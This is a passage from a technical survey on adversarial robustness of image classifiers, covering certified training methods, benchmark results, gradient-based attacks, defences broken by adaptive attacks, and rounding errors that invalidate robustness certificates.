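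CROWN's choice of slope for each unit's lower line makes its bound discontinuous. Suppose the margin is the output of a single ReLU unit. If the unit's input lies between −1.01 and 1, CROWN uses a slope of 0, and the lower bound on the margin is 0. A tiny change in the weights might move the range to between −1 and 1.01, where CROWN uses a slope of 1. The bound then drops to −1, though the true minimum is still 0, and the loss jumps from 0.69 to 1.31. Gradient descent relies on the slope of the loss at the current weights, which doesn't reflect the jump. Interval bounds are continuous, though they have kinks.

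DeepZ, which uses parallel upper and lower lines, is continuous. But on an MNIST network, Jovanović and colleagues found that its bound was already highly sensitive to the weights very early in training. They give this as the reason it trains badly. One likely source of the sensitivity is the slope of the lines, $u/(u-l)$, because $l$ and $u$ both depend on the weights and a deep network multiplies many such ratios.

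Mao and colleagues offered another explanation. As Melis and colleagues summarise it, interval training makes a network's interval bounds tight, unlike training with other relaxations. The two explanations are compatible, but if poor optimisation is the main problem, tighter relaxations should outperform interval training when the optimiser can handle jumps. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* says that networks trained with tighter relaxations have greater representational power, and that researchers have begun to work on the optimisation problems.

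Kaulen and colleagues add some indirect evidence from CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output, and normally shifts to pure interval bounds during training. They let an optimiser choose how much of the CROWN bound to keep at the end. On CIFAR-10, the best settings kept a larger share at radius 2/255 and almost none at 8/255, so the tighter bound can help at a small radius. This fits the optimisation account, because a smaller ball leaves fewer unstable units whose lines could switch, but the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

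### The price in accuracy in 2026

For the 2026 verification competition, Konstantin Kaulen supplied six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test images.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
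| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, training a network to be certifiable greatly reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained CNN-7 that De Palma used at this radius classified 78.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly, 21 points more than the competition network, but the verifier certified none of the first 500 images.

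Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. The true robust accuracy of the first network in the table therefore lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. For the wide network at the same radius, it lies between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent. The wide network may be the more robust one, and a faster verifier could reverse their order by certified accuracy.

Two groups tried to improve certified training in 2026 with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both cases the teacher is an adversarially trained CNN-7 that is accurate and hard to attack but almost impossible to certify. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to CC-IBP when the student's last hidden layer differs from the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack term of MTL-IBP with one that trains the student to reproduce, from the attacked image, the class probabilities that the teacher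 gives for the unaltered one. It keeps the interval loss that enforces certifiability.

The next table gives the standard and certified accuracies, in per cent, that Melis and colleagues compiled. The figures for interval training, SABR and MTL-IBP come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark for which Mao and colleagues re-tuned older methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
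|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks in this table, but it leads the next method by at most half a point. The competition network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and the wide TinyImageNet network, each trained with plain MTL-IBP, beat it on both measures, though the TinyImageNet network is larger.

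Melis and colleagues also ran the two distillation methods in the same software with the same teacher. AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.2 per cent at 2/255, and CC-Dist reached 59.8, almost five points below its published result. The settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that one form of distillation is better than the other.

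Their claim that the teachers have a certified accuracy of about zero also needs some care, because it is based on ten images per teacher. De Palma certified 17.4 per cent of 500 images for a TinyImageNet teacher. At that rate, a sample of ten images would include no certified images about 15 per cent of the time.

MNIST is much easier. AD-CERT certified 98.5 per cent at radius 0.1 and 94.0 per cent at 0.3, with standard accuracy near 99 per cent in both cases. In 2018, the network in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* reached a certified accuracy of 65 per cent at 0.1. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, all the additions to interval training for ReLU networks have together raised certified accuracy by about half a point and standard accuracy by about five points.

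### Tuning and the test set

Papers on certified training usually report one version of each network, although every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves. For each method and benchmark, they ran 300 training trials with an automatic optimiser, kept the networks that no other network beat on both measures, and verified some of these with α,β-CROWN.

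Older methods improved considerably under this treatment. CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of standard accuracy over the best published result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, all four methods tested, including interval training from 2018, contributed networks to the combined curve. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled and that recent advances are smaller than papers suggest. SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly ahead at the smaller radii, with SABR mostly leading where standard accuracy mattered more and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy mattered more.

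The researchers also examined the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test set. They followed it in their main experiments so that others could compare the numbers. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held back for tuning, and the resulting curves were worse on the test set for every method. They take this as proof that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Holding back training images may also have lowered accuracy, so tuning on the test set may not explain the whole difference. Each certificate in these papers is still valid for its own image, but the average is a less reliable forecast for new images.

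### Ten networks and ten random seeds

Training depends on a random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4 per cent, so the ten accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of the first 100 test images.

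| ℓ∞ radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Le and Cao compared this spread with the largest gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The biggest gain was 9.85 points. They conclude that the published improvements are probably unconvincing.

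The spread across seeds is too large to come from sampling error alone. With 100 images, a share near 54 per cent has a sampling error of about five points, while the observed standard deviation is 28.9. Ten seeds leave the exact size of the spread uncertain, but under the usual normal approximation the data are compatible with a true standard deviation as low as 20 points, which is still very large.

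Whether it carries over to the 11 papers is much less clear. Le and Cao used ordinary cross-entropy training, with nothing added to make the networks robust or easy to verify. Their radius of 0.007 is less than a tenth of the 0.1 at which certified training reaches 98 per cent on the same dataset. At 0.007 the mean certified share was falling by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in radius, so small differences in the radius to which networks can be certified produce large differences in their shares. The study also measures only what a verifier can prove in five minutes, so some of the ten networks may have lower shares because they have more unstable units, not because they are less robust.

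Certified training appears to vary far less. De Palma repeated each CC-Dist and CC-IBP experiment six times, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for mean certified accuracy ranged from ±0.15 to ±0.50 points, which implies a standard deviation across runs of well under one point. CC-Dist's lead on CIFAR-10 exceeds these intervals at 2/255 (64.43 against 63.51 per cent) but not at 8/255 (35.05 against 34.89). These runs used other datasets, larger networks and full test sets, so they don't isolate the effect of training, but they do show that a spread of 29 points is not a general property of certified accuracy. Le and Cao's advice to report confidence intervals is still sound, since many of the gains in the tables above are smaller than half a point.

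Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that gives a high certified share on some images does so on others. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' certified shares on one half with those on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 96.6 per cent at every radius. On a second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars classified by whether they showed frost, it ranged from 31.1 to 83.4 per cent, depending on the radius.

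The paper's introduction and results give minimum correlations of 96.6 and 31.1 per cent, but its discussion of earlier research gives 96.3 and 45.5. The 45.5 is the Mars correlation at one middle radius, and the 96.3 matches no entry in the results table. The table is the better guide, though both pairs show the contrast between the datasets. With only ten networks, the measured Mars correlation of 31 per cent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −40 to 79 per cent. The seeds also differed less on Mars images, by 5 to 12 points, and each half held only 50 images, so chance could easily hide a real difference between networks.

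### Two explanations of the ceiling

Even the best networks certify about two thirds of CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and little more than a third at 8/255. One view is that the data don't impose this limit. Leino cites a 2020 finding by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues that images with different labels in the standard datasets lie much further apart than the radii papers try to certify. If every two such images are more than 2ε apart, their balls of radius ε don't overlap, so some classifier gives the correct label throughout every ball. By Leino's theorem on Lipschitz functions, a Lipschitz bound can certify some such classifier completely in the ℓ2 norm. On this view, the limit comes from the networks, the bounds and the training. Leino attributes part of it to piecewise linearity.

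Zhang and Sun argue that overlap between classes limits the accuracy that can be certified. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can reach when the same input can belong to more than one class. Requiring the decision to stay constant within a ball around each input raises this minimum. Suppose an input is a single number and two classes are equally common, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 0.9 to 1.9. Between 0.9 and 1 no rule does better than guessing, so at least 5 per cent of all inputs are misclassified. If the decision must also be stable under changes of 0.05, inputs within 0.05 of the decision boundary count as errors too, and the minimum rises to 10 per cent.

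A finite sample from the overlapping classes in this example will rarely contain two identical numbers, so its points are separated at a small enough radius. A classifier that switches labels back and forth between neighbouring points gets all of them right, but it will still be wrong on many new points. The separation argument therefore shows that perfect robust accuracy is possible on the images in the dataset. Extending this to future images requires assuming that they will be separated in the same way, and that a network can find the right boundary from the training images. The argument puts no limit on how complicated that boundary might be.

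A Bayes-error limit would apply to every classifier on future images, but calculating it requires knowing how the classes are distributed in a space of thousands of dimensions. Nobody can observe that distribution, so any estimate depends on a model of how images and labels vary around the samples. A model that spreads each class too widely overstates how much the classes overlap. People label CIFAR-10 images the same way after a change of two brightness steps per pixel, which suggests that real overlap at that radius comes mainly from images that were already ambiguous.

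A Bayes-error limit applies to all classifiers, so any network that beats a plateau shows that the plateau is not the limit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ReLU networks have stayed near 35 or 36 per cent, but SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network that sorts its activations and has no ReLU units, certified 40.39 per cent. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius. At 2/255, SortNet is far behind the best ReLU networks, which cluster between 64 and 66 per cent. Because some checks did not finish, the best competition network could be robust on up to 72.6 per cent of the images at this radius.

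## Attack-based tests on the same classifiers

When a verifier times out on an image, finding one adversarial example would settle whether the classifier is robust there. Attacks search for such an example directly. They need only ordinary passes through the network, so they also work on classifiers far too large for any verifier.

### How the attacks search

An attack at radius ε tries to raise the loss $\ell$ for the true label $y$ as far as possible without leaving the ball. The fast gradient method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss with its linear approximation at $x$. Under that approximation, the best move in the ℓ∞ norm shifts every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

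$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\big).$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, this one step gives the worst perturbation in the ball. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_k,y))\big).$$

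Clipping brings every feature back to within ε of its original value. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) used 20 steps of 0.15ε for attacks with full access to the network, so a feature could move up to 3ε in total. Croce and colleagues used 40 steps that add up to 2ε, the width of the ε-ball.

PGD tests one radius at a time. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. In outline, it minimises

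$$\|\delta\|_p + \lambda\,\max\Big(0,\ \min_{j\neq c} m_j(x+\delta)\Big),$$

where $m_j$ is the margin over class $j$. The second term is positive while the decision holds and drops to zero once a rival class catches up. If the constant λ is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the input alone. If λ is very large, the size of the perturbation hardly counts. The attack therefore repeats the minimisation for different values of λ, chosen by binary search, and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked. Croce and colleagues allowed 20 rounds of this search and 10,000 optimiser steps.

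AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so it needs no tuning for each network. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. The third moves towards the nearest apparent decision boundary, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that reduce the margin. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

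### Why gradient attacks need a nearly linear network

The gradient at an input describes the network exactly only within one linear region, so it is exact for any step shorter than $d_B$, the distance to the region's edge. Attacks take much longer steps. With the settings of Croce and colleagues at ε = 0.1, each PGD step moves an MNIST pixel by 0.005, for a total ℓ2 distance of up to 0.14. Hanin and Rolnick's measurements suggest that in an ordinary network with 1,024 hidden units, the nearest region boundary is on average at most about 0.0015 away, so one step is about a hundred times as long. The step succeeds only if the slopes in the regions it crosses are similar to the slope at the start. An attack therefore needs the network to be roughly linear over a much longer distance than the radius within which the region theorem requires exact linearity.

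An attack can therefore fail on a network that is easy to fool. Suppose a network with a single input $t$ has margin $1 - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.1)$. At $t=0$ the slope is zero, so PGD never moves from there and finds no adversarial example, however large ε is, even though the decision changes at $t=0.2$. The region theorem certifies a radius of 0.1, the distance to the kink.

Starting from random points in the ball helps in this example. At ε = 0.3, a third of the starting points lie to the right of the kink, and from there the gradient leads to the decision boundary. The probability that ten random starts all miss this region is about 1.7 per cent. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a random start is much less likely to land in such a region.

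The loss can also hide a useful gradient. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but it raises a margin of 2 to 200. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then on the order of $e^{-200}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. One of the two PGD versions in AutoAttack uses a loss that divides the margin by another difference between scores, so the scale cancels out.

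### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

Many defences looked strong because they stopped the attacks of their day without removing the adversarial examples. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) lists a series of them. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, and then several methods for detecting adversarial examples. He et al. broke combinations of weak defences.

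In the best-known case, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences that the ICLR conference had just accepted in 2018. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) reports that seven of them, more than half of those proposed there, were vulnerable. Athalye and colleagues attributed the false robustness to what they called obfuscated gradients. Some defences added a step with no useful gradient to the network, such as rounding. Some randomised the input, so the gradient changed between runs, and others made the gradient vanish or explode.

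Attackers can counter each trick. They can run the network normally but replace the rounding step with a smooth function when computing the gradient, or average the gradient over many random runs. An attack designed around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations, but in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had done so. The inventors' attacks were too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the defence.

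RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any recorded attack has reached. On 2 April 2026, its list for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 had 99 entries. The two figures were equal for 83 of them and differed by at most 0.13 percentage points for another 11. For the remaining five, stronger attacks lowered the accuracy by between 0.4 and 11 percentage points. All five differ from a plain adversarially trained network in having an unusual activation, an extra operation between layers, or a mixture of several networks.

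In four cases, RobustBench lists the same network with and without an added component. MeanSparse replaces a feature with its average when the two are close, which makes the gradient zero wherever this happens. The adaptive attack therefore substitutes another function when computing the gradient. The neural ODE block passes the features through a differential equation, and the attack reuses adversarial examples made for the network without the block. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench as it stood a day later.

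| Addition and dataset | Without it, AutoAttack | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four additions raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 to 4.7 points over the original networks, but every gain disappeared under the adaptive attack. The additions may not have weakened the networks, since researchers probably attacked the altered networks harder than the original ones.

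Marro and Lombardi offer a mathematical reason why defences fail against attacks so often. They prove that finding a perturbation that changes a ReLU classifier's decision is NP-complete, while finding weights for which no perturbation changes the decision is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even for a single input. The second problem involves a new search over perturbations for every candidate set of weights. Most computer scientists believe that $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems stay hard even for someone who can solve any NP problem in one step.

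Both results concern the worst case, as Marro and Lombardi note. The results explain less about the history than they seem to, because attackers broke these defences with gradient descent and a careful reading of the defence, not by solving an NP-complete problem. Marro and Lombardi also name more ordinary advantages of the attacker, who can study the finished model and needs to succeed on only one input at a time, while the defender must protect a large set of inputs without losing much accuracy.

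### Attacks measured against exact answers

An attack's error can be measured when an exact method can compute the minimal perturbation. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to do this for the Carlini–Wagner attack on an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units, starting from the attack's results. They ran 90 searches, one for each of the nine wrong labels for ten images. In the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of them, and the attack's perturbations were on average 11.6 per cent larger than necessary. On an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex finished 81, and the average excess was the same.

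In many instances the true minimum distortion was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the distortion the attack found. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, often after starting in the wrong direction. When they first took a small step towards the true minimum, gradient descent reached it. Random steps did not help much.

The region theorem allowed a larger test. Croce and colleagues trained a traffic sign network with one hidden layer using their regulariser, and computed the exact minimum ℓ2 adversarial perturbation for 12,596 of the 12,630 test points. They could do this because the decision boundary lay closer to these points than the edge of the linear region. The Carlini–Wagner attack found perturbations at least 10 per cent larger than the minimum on 2,330 of these points, and at least 20 per cent larger on 1,145. The largest difference was 235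 per cent, more than three times the minimum. The attack took 16,327 seconds, and computing the certificates and exact minima took 1,701.

These misses are surprising because the network is affine all the way to the nearest decision boundary. Croce and colleagues don't explain them. One possible cause is that the attack follows the rival class with the highest score, which may not have the nearest boundary, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier with two rivals. Running the attack once for each rival class would find the nearer boundary.

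Using several attacks together reduces the error. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on about 2,250 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using nine networks per dataset (three architectures, each trained in three ways). For each image, they kept the closest adversarial example and compared its distance with the exact ℓ∞ minimum from Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. The attack distances were on average 4.1 per cent too large on MNIST and 2.2 per cent too large on CIFAR-10. A straight line fitted to the attack distances predicted the exact ones almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. They suggest using such a line to correct the attack's result. The corrected distance is a better estimate, but it is not a guaranteed upper or lower bound on the exact one.

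More computation made little difference to accuracy. A faster version of the attacks, which took eight hours on one desktop computer, had average errors of 4.7 and 2.0 per cent. Dropping the fast gradient method and random noise from the seven attacks barely changed the results, and three well-chosen attacks gave predictions of the exact distances nearly as good as those from all seven.

The study probably overstates how well attacks work on networks in use, for two reasons. Its networks have only 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 ones classify about half the images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the images for which the solver didn't find the exact minimum, on average 12 per cent for MNIST and 16 per cent for CIFAR-10. Those images may well be harder for attacks too, since units that switch within the ball slow down the solver and also change the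 gradient that an attack follows.

A small error in distance can still mean a sizeable error in accuracy. At ε = 0.1, an attack that always overshoots by 4 per cent wrongly passes the images whose minimal perturbation lies between about 0.096 and 0.1. The error in accuracy therefore depends on how many images lie in that band. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on five MNIST cases in which their verifier settled every test image. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly classified images with an adversarial example within ε for which PGD found none.

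| Network | ε (ℓ∞) | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
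| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD missed more vulnerable images as the radius grew. Tjeng and colleagues found it far more likely to miss one when the minimal perturbation was close to ε, where only a small part of the ball contains adversarial examples. These tests used a single attack from 2017, so AutoAttack would probably miss fewer images.

On small networks, strong combinations of attacks usually come within about 5 per cent of the minimal perturbation, and a single attack within about 12 per cent. These figures are averages, and the result for one image can still be off by a factor of three. Nobody has exact minima for the large networks at the top of the rankings, so applying the figures to them is a guess.

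### The gap on adversarially trained networks

Certificates can err much further in the other direction, by underestimating robustness. Croce and colleagues adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and tested it on 1,000 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Attacks and a mixed-integer solver together found errors on 3.0 per cent of the images, including the few that the network misclassified without perturbation. They also tried to certify each image with Wong and Kolter's relaxation and the solver, allowing up to 120 seconds per image and accepting a proof from either. They certified none, so the network's robust accuracy on these images could be anything from 0 to 97 per cent.

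The next table compares this training method with the one that adds the regulariser that enlarges the linear regions. All the networks have the same type of convolutional architecture.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Adversarial training: broken | Adversarial training: not certified | Regulariser added: broken | Regulariser added: not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.0% | 100% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
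| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 21.5% | 73.0% | 26.6% | 30.7% |
| Traffic signs | 4/255 | 29.5% | 81.0% | 38.3% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 52.5% | 88.5% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

The regulariser appears to improve robustness enormously when judged only by the certificates, but to do slight harm on the first three datasets when judged only by the attacks. The data fit both conclusions, because in those three rows the range for the adversarially trained network contains the whole range for the other network. The ranges also overlap in the CIFAR-10 row, so the comparison is open there too.

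The width of such a gap depends on the verifier, its time limit and how well it suits the network, so it does not measure how vulnerable the network is. Tjeng and colleagues adversarially trained a network with the same architecture as the MNIST network and gave their solver up to 1,200 seconds per image. They certified 92.8 per cent of the test images, found adversarial examples or errors for 4.21 per cent and left 3 per cent unresolved. The longer time limit may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two networks were trained separately and about half of the training images that Croce and colleagues used were unaltered.

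*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) compares three verification methods at ε = 0.1 on networks trained with CC-IBP, keeping the weights fixed. Interval bounds certified 94.30 per cent of the images, CROWN with intervals 96.37 per cent, and branch and bound 98.43 per cent. Going by interval bounds alone, 5.7 per cent of the images might be vulnerable or misclassified, but branch and bound shows that at most 1.6 per cent are.

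Networks trained with one type of bound often do badly when verified with another. *Cascading Robustness Verification* gives this as one reason a single verifier can underestimate robustness. Adversarial training optimises no bound, so it suits no verifier in particular. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, Croce and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the average ℓ2 perturbation the attack needed from 0.98 to 1.23, while the average certificate fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

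On very small networks, attack results can be checked against exact minimal perturbations. Carlini and colleagues computed these for their 24-unit-wide MNIST network before and after adversarial training, and compared them on the 35 searches that Reluplex completed for both. The average rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack gave averages of 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The improvement therefore holds against every future attack on those images, and the attack had estimated it almost exactly. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units, and the result doesn't prove that the same is true of larger ones.

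### Rankings under attack beside certified accuracy

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies at the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The first three rows come from the RobustBench list of 2 April 2026 and the last two from the certified training results in the previous section. The fourth network's upper bound comes from the verifier, which left 1.34 per cent of the images unresolved.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | Upper bound on robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
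|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leader, wide residual network | 93.68% | 73.71% | none listed |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | none listed |
| CROWN-IBP, five-layer network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| MTL-IBP, CNN-7, 2026 competition | 57.19% | 36.83% | 35.49% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |

The top entry on the list was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the dataset. Only one of the 99 entries, the CROWN-IBP network, is listed with a certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy lies between that figure and its accuracy under attack, a range of 0.4 points. The top entry has no certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy might in principle be far below the 73.71 per cent measured under attack.

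Past attack results make a large error in the robust accuracy figures unlikely. A newer attack called MALT lowered the CIFAR-100 leader's figure by 0.01 points, and the figures for most CIFAR-10 entries have not changed since AutoAttack first tested them. This evidence is limited because most of the attacks follow gradients in similar ways and could miss the same adversarial examples. Earlier defences also withstood attacks until someone found the right one, but they had features that disturbed gradients, whereas the leader is an ordinary network with ordinary adversarial training.

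For ImageNet, the standard ℓ∞ radius is 4/255. In mid-2024 the best reported accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.64 per cent, for a network with MeanSparse added, and the previous best was 59.56. Adaptive attacks lowered MeanSparse's accuracy on the smaller datasets, so the older figure is safer. Randomized smoothing has no comparable number, because covering the ℓ∞ ball takes an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1, twice the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified few images.

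### Which measure an evaluator needs

An attack is the right tool for testing a claim that a system is robust, because a single success refutes the claim. A failed attack is informative only if it targeted the whole system, including any preprocessing, and was adapted to the defence. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations it tested from the original publications. The ranking's maintainers still invite adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack warns that its estimate of robustness may be too high. Attacks are also the only option at present for the most accurate networks.

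An evaluator can be sure that network A is more robust than network B on a test set if A's certified accuracy exceeds B's accuracy under attack. For example, SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent is higher than the 38.50 per cent that a residual network trained with curvature regularisation scores under AutoAttack, even though the residual network is 28 points more accurate on unaltered images. Two attack results aren't enough to rank the networks, because the attack may be more effective against one of them, and two certified accuracies aren't enough either. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recommends comparing networks by complete verification, which removes the problem when the networks are small enough for it to finish.

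Anyone who relies on an individual decision, or wants protection from attacks not yet invented, needs a certificate. Marro and Lombardi propose a compromise for deployment, called Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on every input and flags the input if it finds a different decision within ε. If an attacker has moved an image $x$ by at most ε to a point $x'$ with a new label, then $x$ lies within ε of $x'$ and has a different label, so an exact search around $x'$ must find a change and the system flags $x'$.

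The guarantee depends on an exact search, which requires solving an NP-hard problem for every input. If an ordinary attack replaces the exact search, every flag still marks a real weakness, but an input without a flag has no guarantee. The system also flags unaltered inputs that lie close to the decision boundary, and a person or a slower model then has to classify them.

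## Errors found in certificates and verifiers

A certificate covers attacks not yet invented only if its proof is correct and the program that computes it does what the proof assumes. Researchers have found failures of both kinds, and rounding causes many of them. The theorems behind certificates are about real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of each operation to a nearby number it can store. The 32-bit format common for neural networks keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and the 64-bit format about sixteen. An error in the last digit seldom matters in other computations, but a certificate guarantees that the decision holds up to a stated distance, and rounding that distance up can make the guarantee false.

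### A linear classifier with a rounded radius

Rounding can invalidate a certificate even for a linear classifier, whose robust radius has an exact formula. Suppose the margin is $z_1+z_2$, the input is (1, 1), and the computer keeps three significant digits. The true ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is $2/\sqrt2 = 1.4142\dots$. The program stores $\sqrt2$ as 1.41, divides 2 by it, and rounds the result, 1.418, to a certified radius of 1.42. The input (−0.001, 0) has a negative margin and lies $\sqrt{1.001^2+1} \approx 1.415$ from (1, 1), so it is an adversarial example inside the certified ball.

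Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched at ordinary precision for misclassified points within the computed radius. The computed radius may differ from the true one only from the thirteenth decimal place, a gap too small for PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack to find. Their search moves from the input straight towards the boundary by exactly the computed radius, then tries thousands of nearby points by replacing each coordinate of the perturbation with a floating-point number just above or below it. In one case, the program certified an MNIST image to a radius of 333.6087764918925, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, and the search found a misclassified image at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924.

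The computed distance to the altered image is itself rounded, so successes were counted in two ways. The weak test compares the distance computed by an ordinary software library with the certified radius. The strong test requires a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance to be no larger than that radius. In the example above, the input (−0.01, 0) is 1.4213 away, which the three-digit computer rounds to 1.42, so it passes the weak test but not the strong one.

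| Certificate | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, random classifiers | weak | about 50% |
| Linear formula, random classifiers | strong | about 5% |
| Linear formula, 45 MNIST classifiers for pairs of digits | weak | up to 23.2% |
| Linear formula, the same 45 classifiers | strong | up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, one hidden unit | weak | 2.6% |
| Mixed-integer solver, 100 hidden units | weak | 15.8% |
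| Mixed-integer solver, 100 hidden units that are always on | weak | 60.8% |

For an exact formula, all of these rates should be zero. The rate for random classifiers levels off near one half because the attack works only when the computed radius is too large, and rounding makes it too large about half the time.

The rates for the neural networks are harder to interpret because Jin and colleagues moved the image in tiny steps until the decision changed, then ran the verifier on exactly the distance moved. The 15.8 per cent is therefore the share of wrong answers in the hardest possible case. At a fixed radius of 0.1, this error would probably occur only if an adversarial example lay almost exactly 0.1 from the image.

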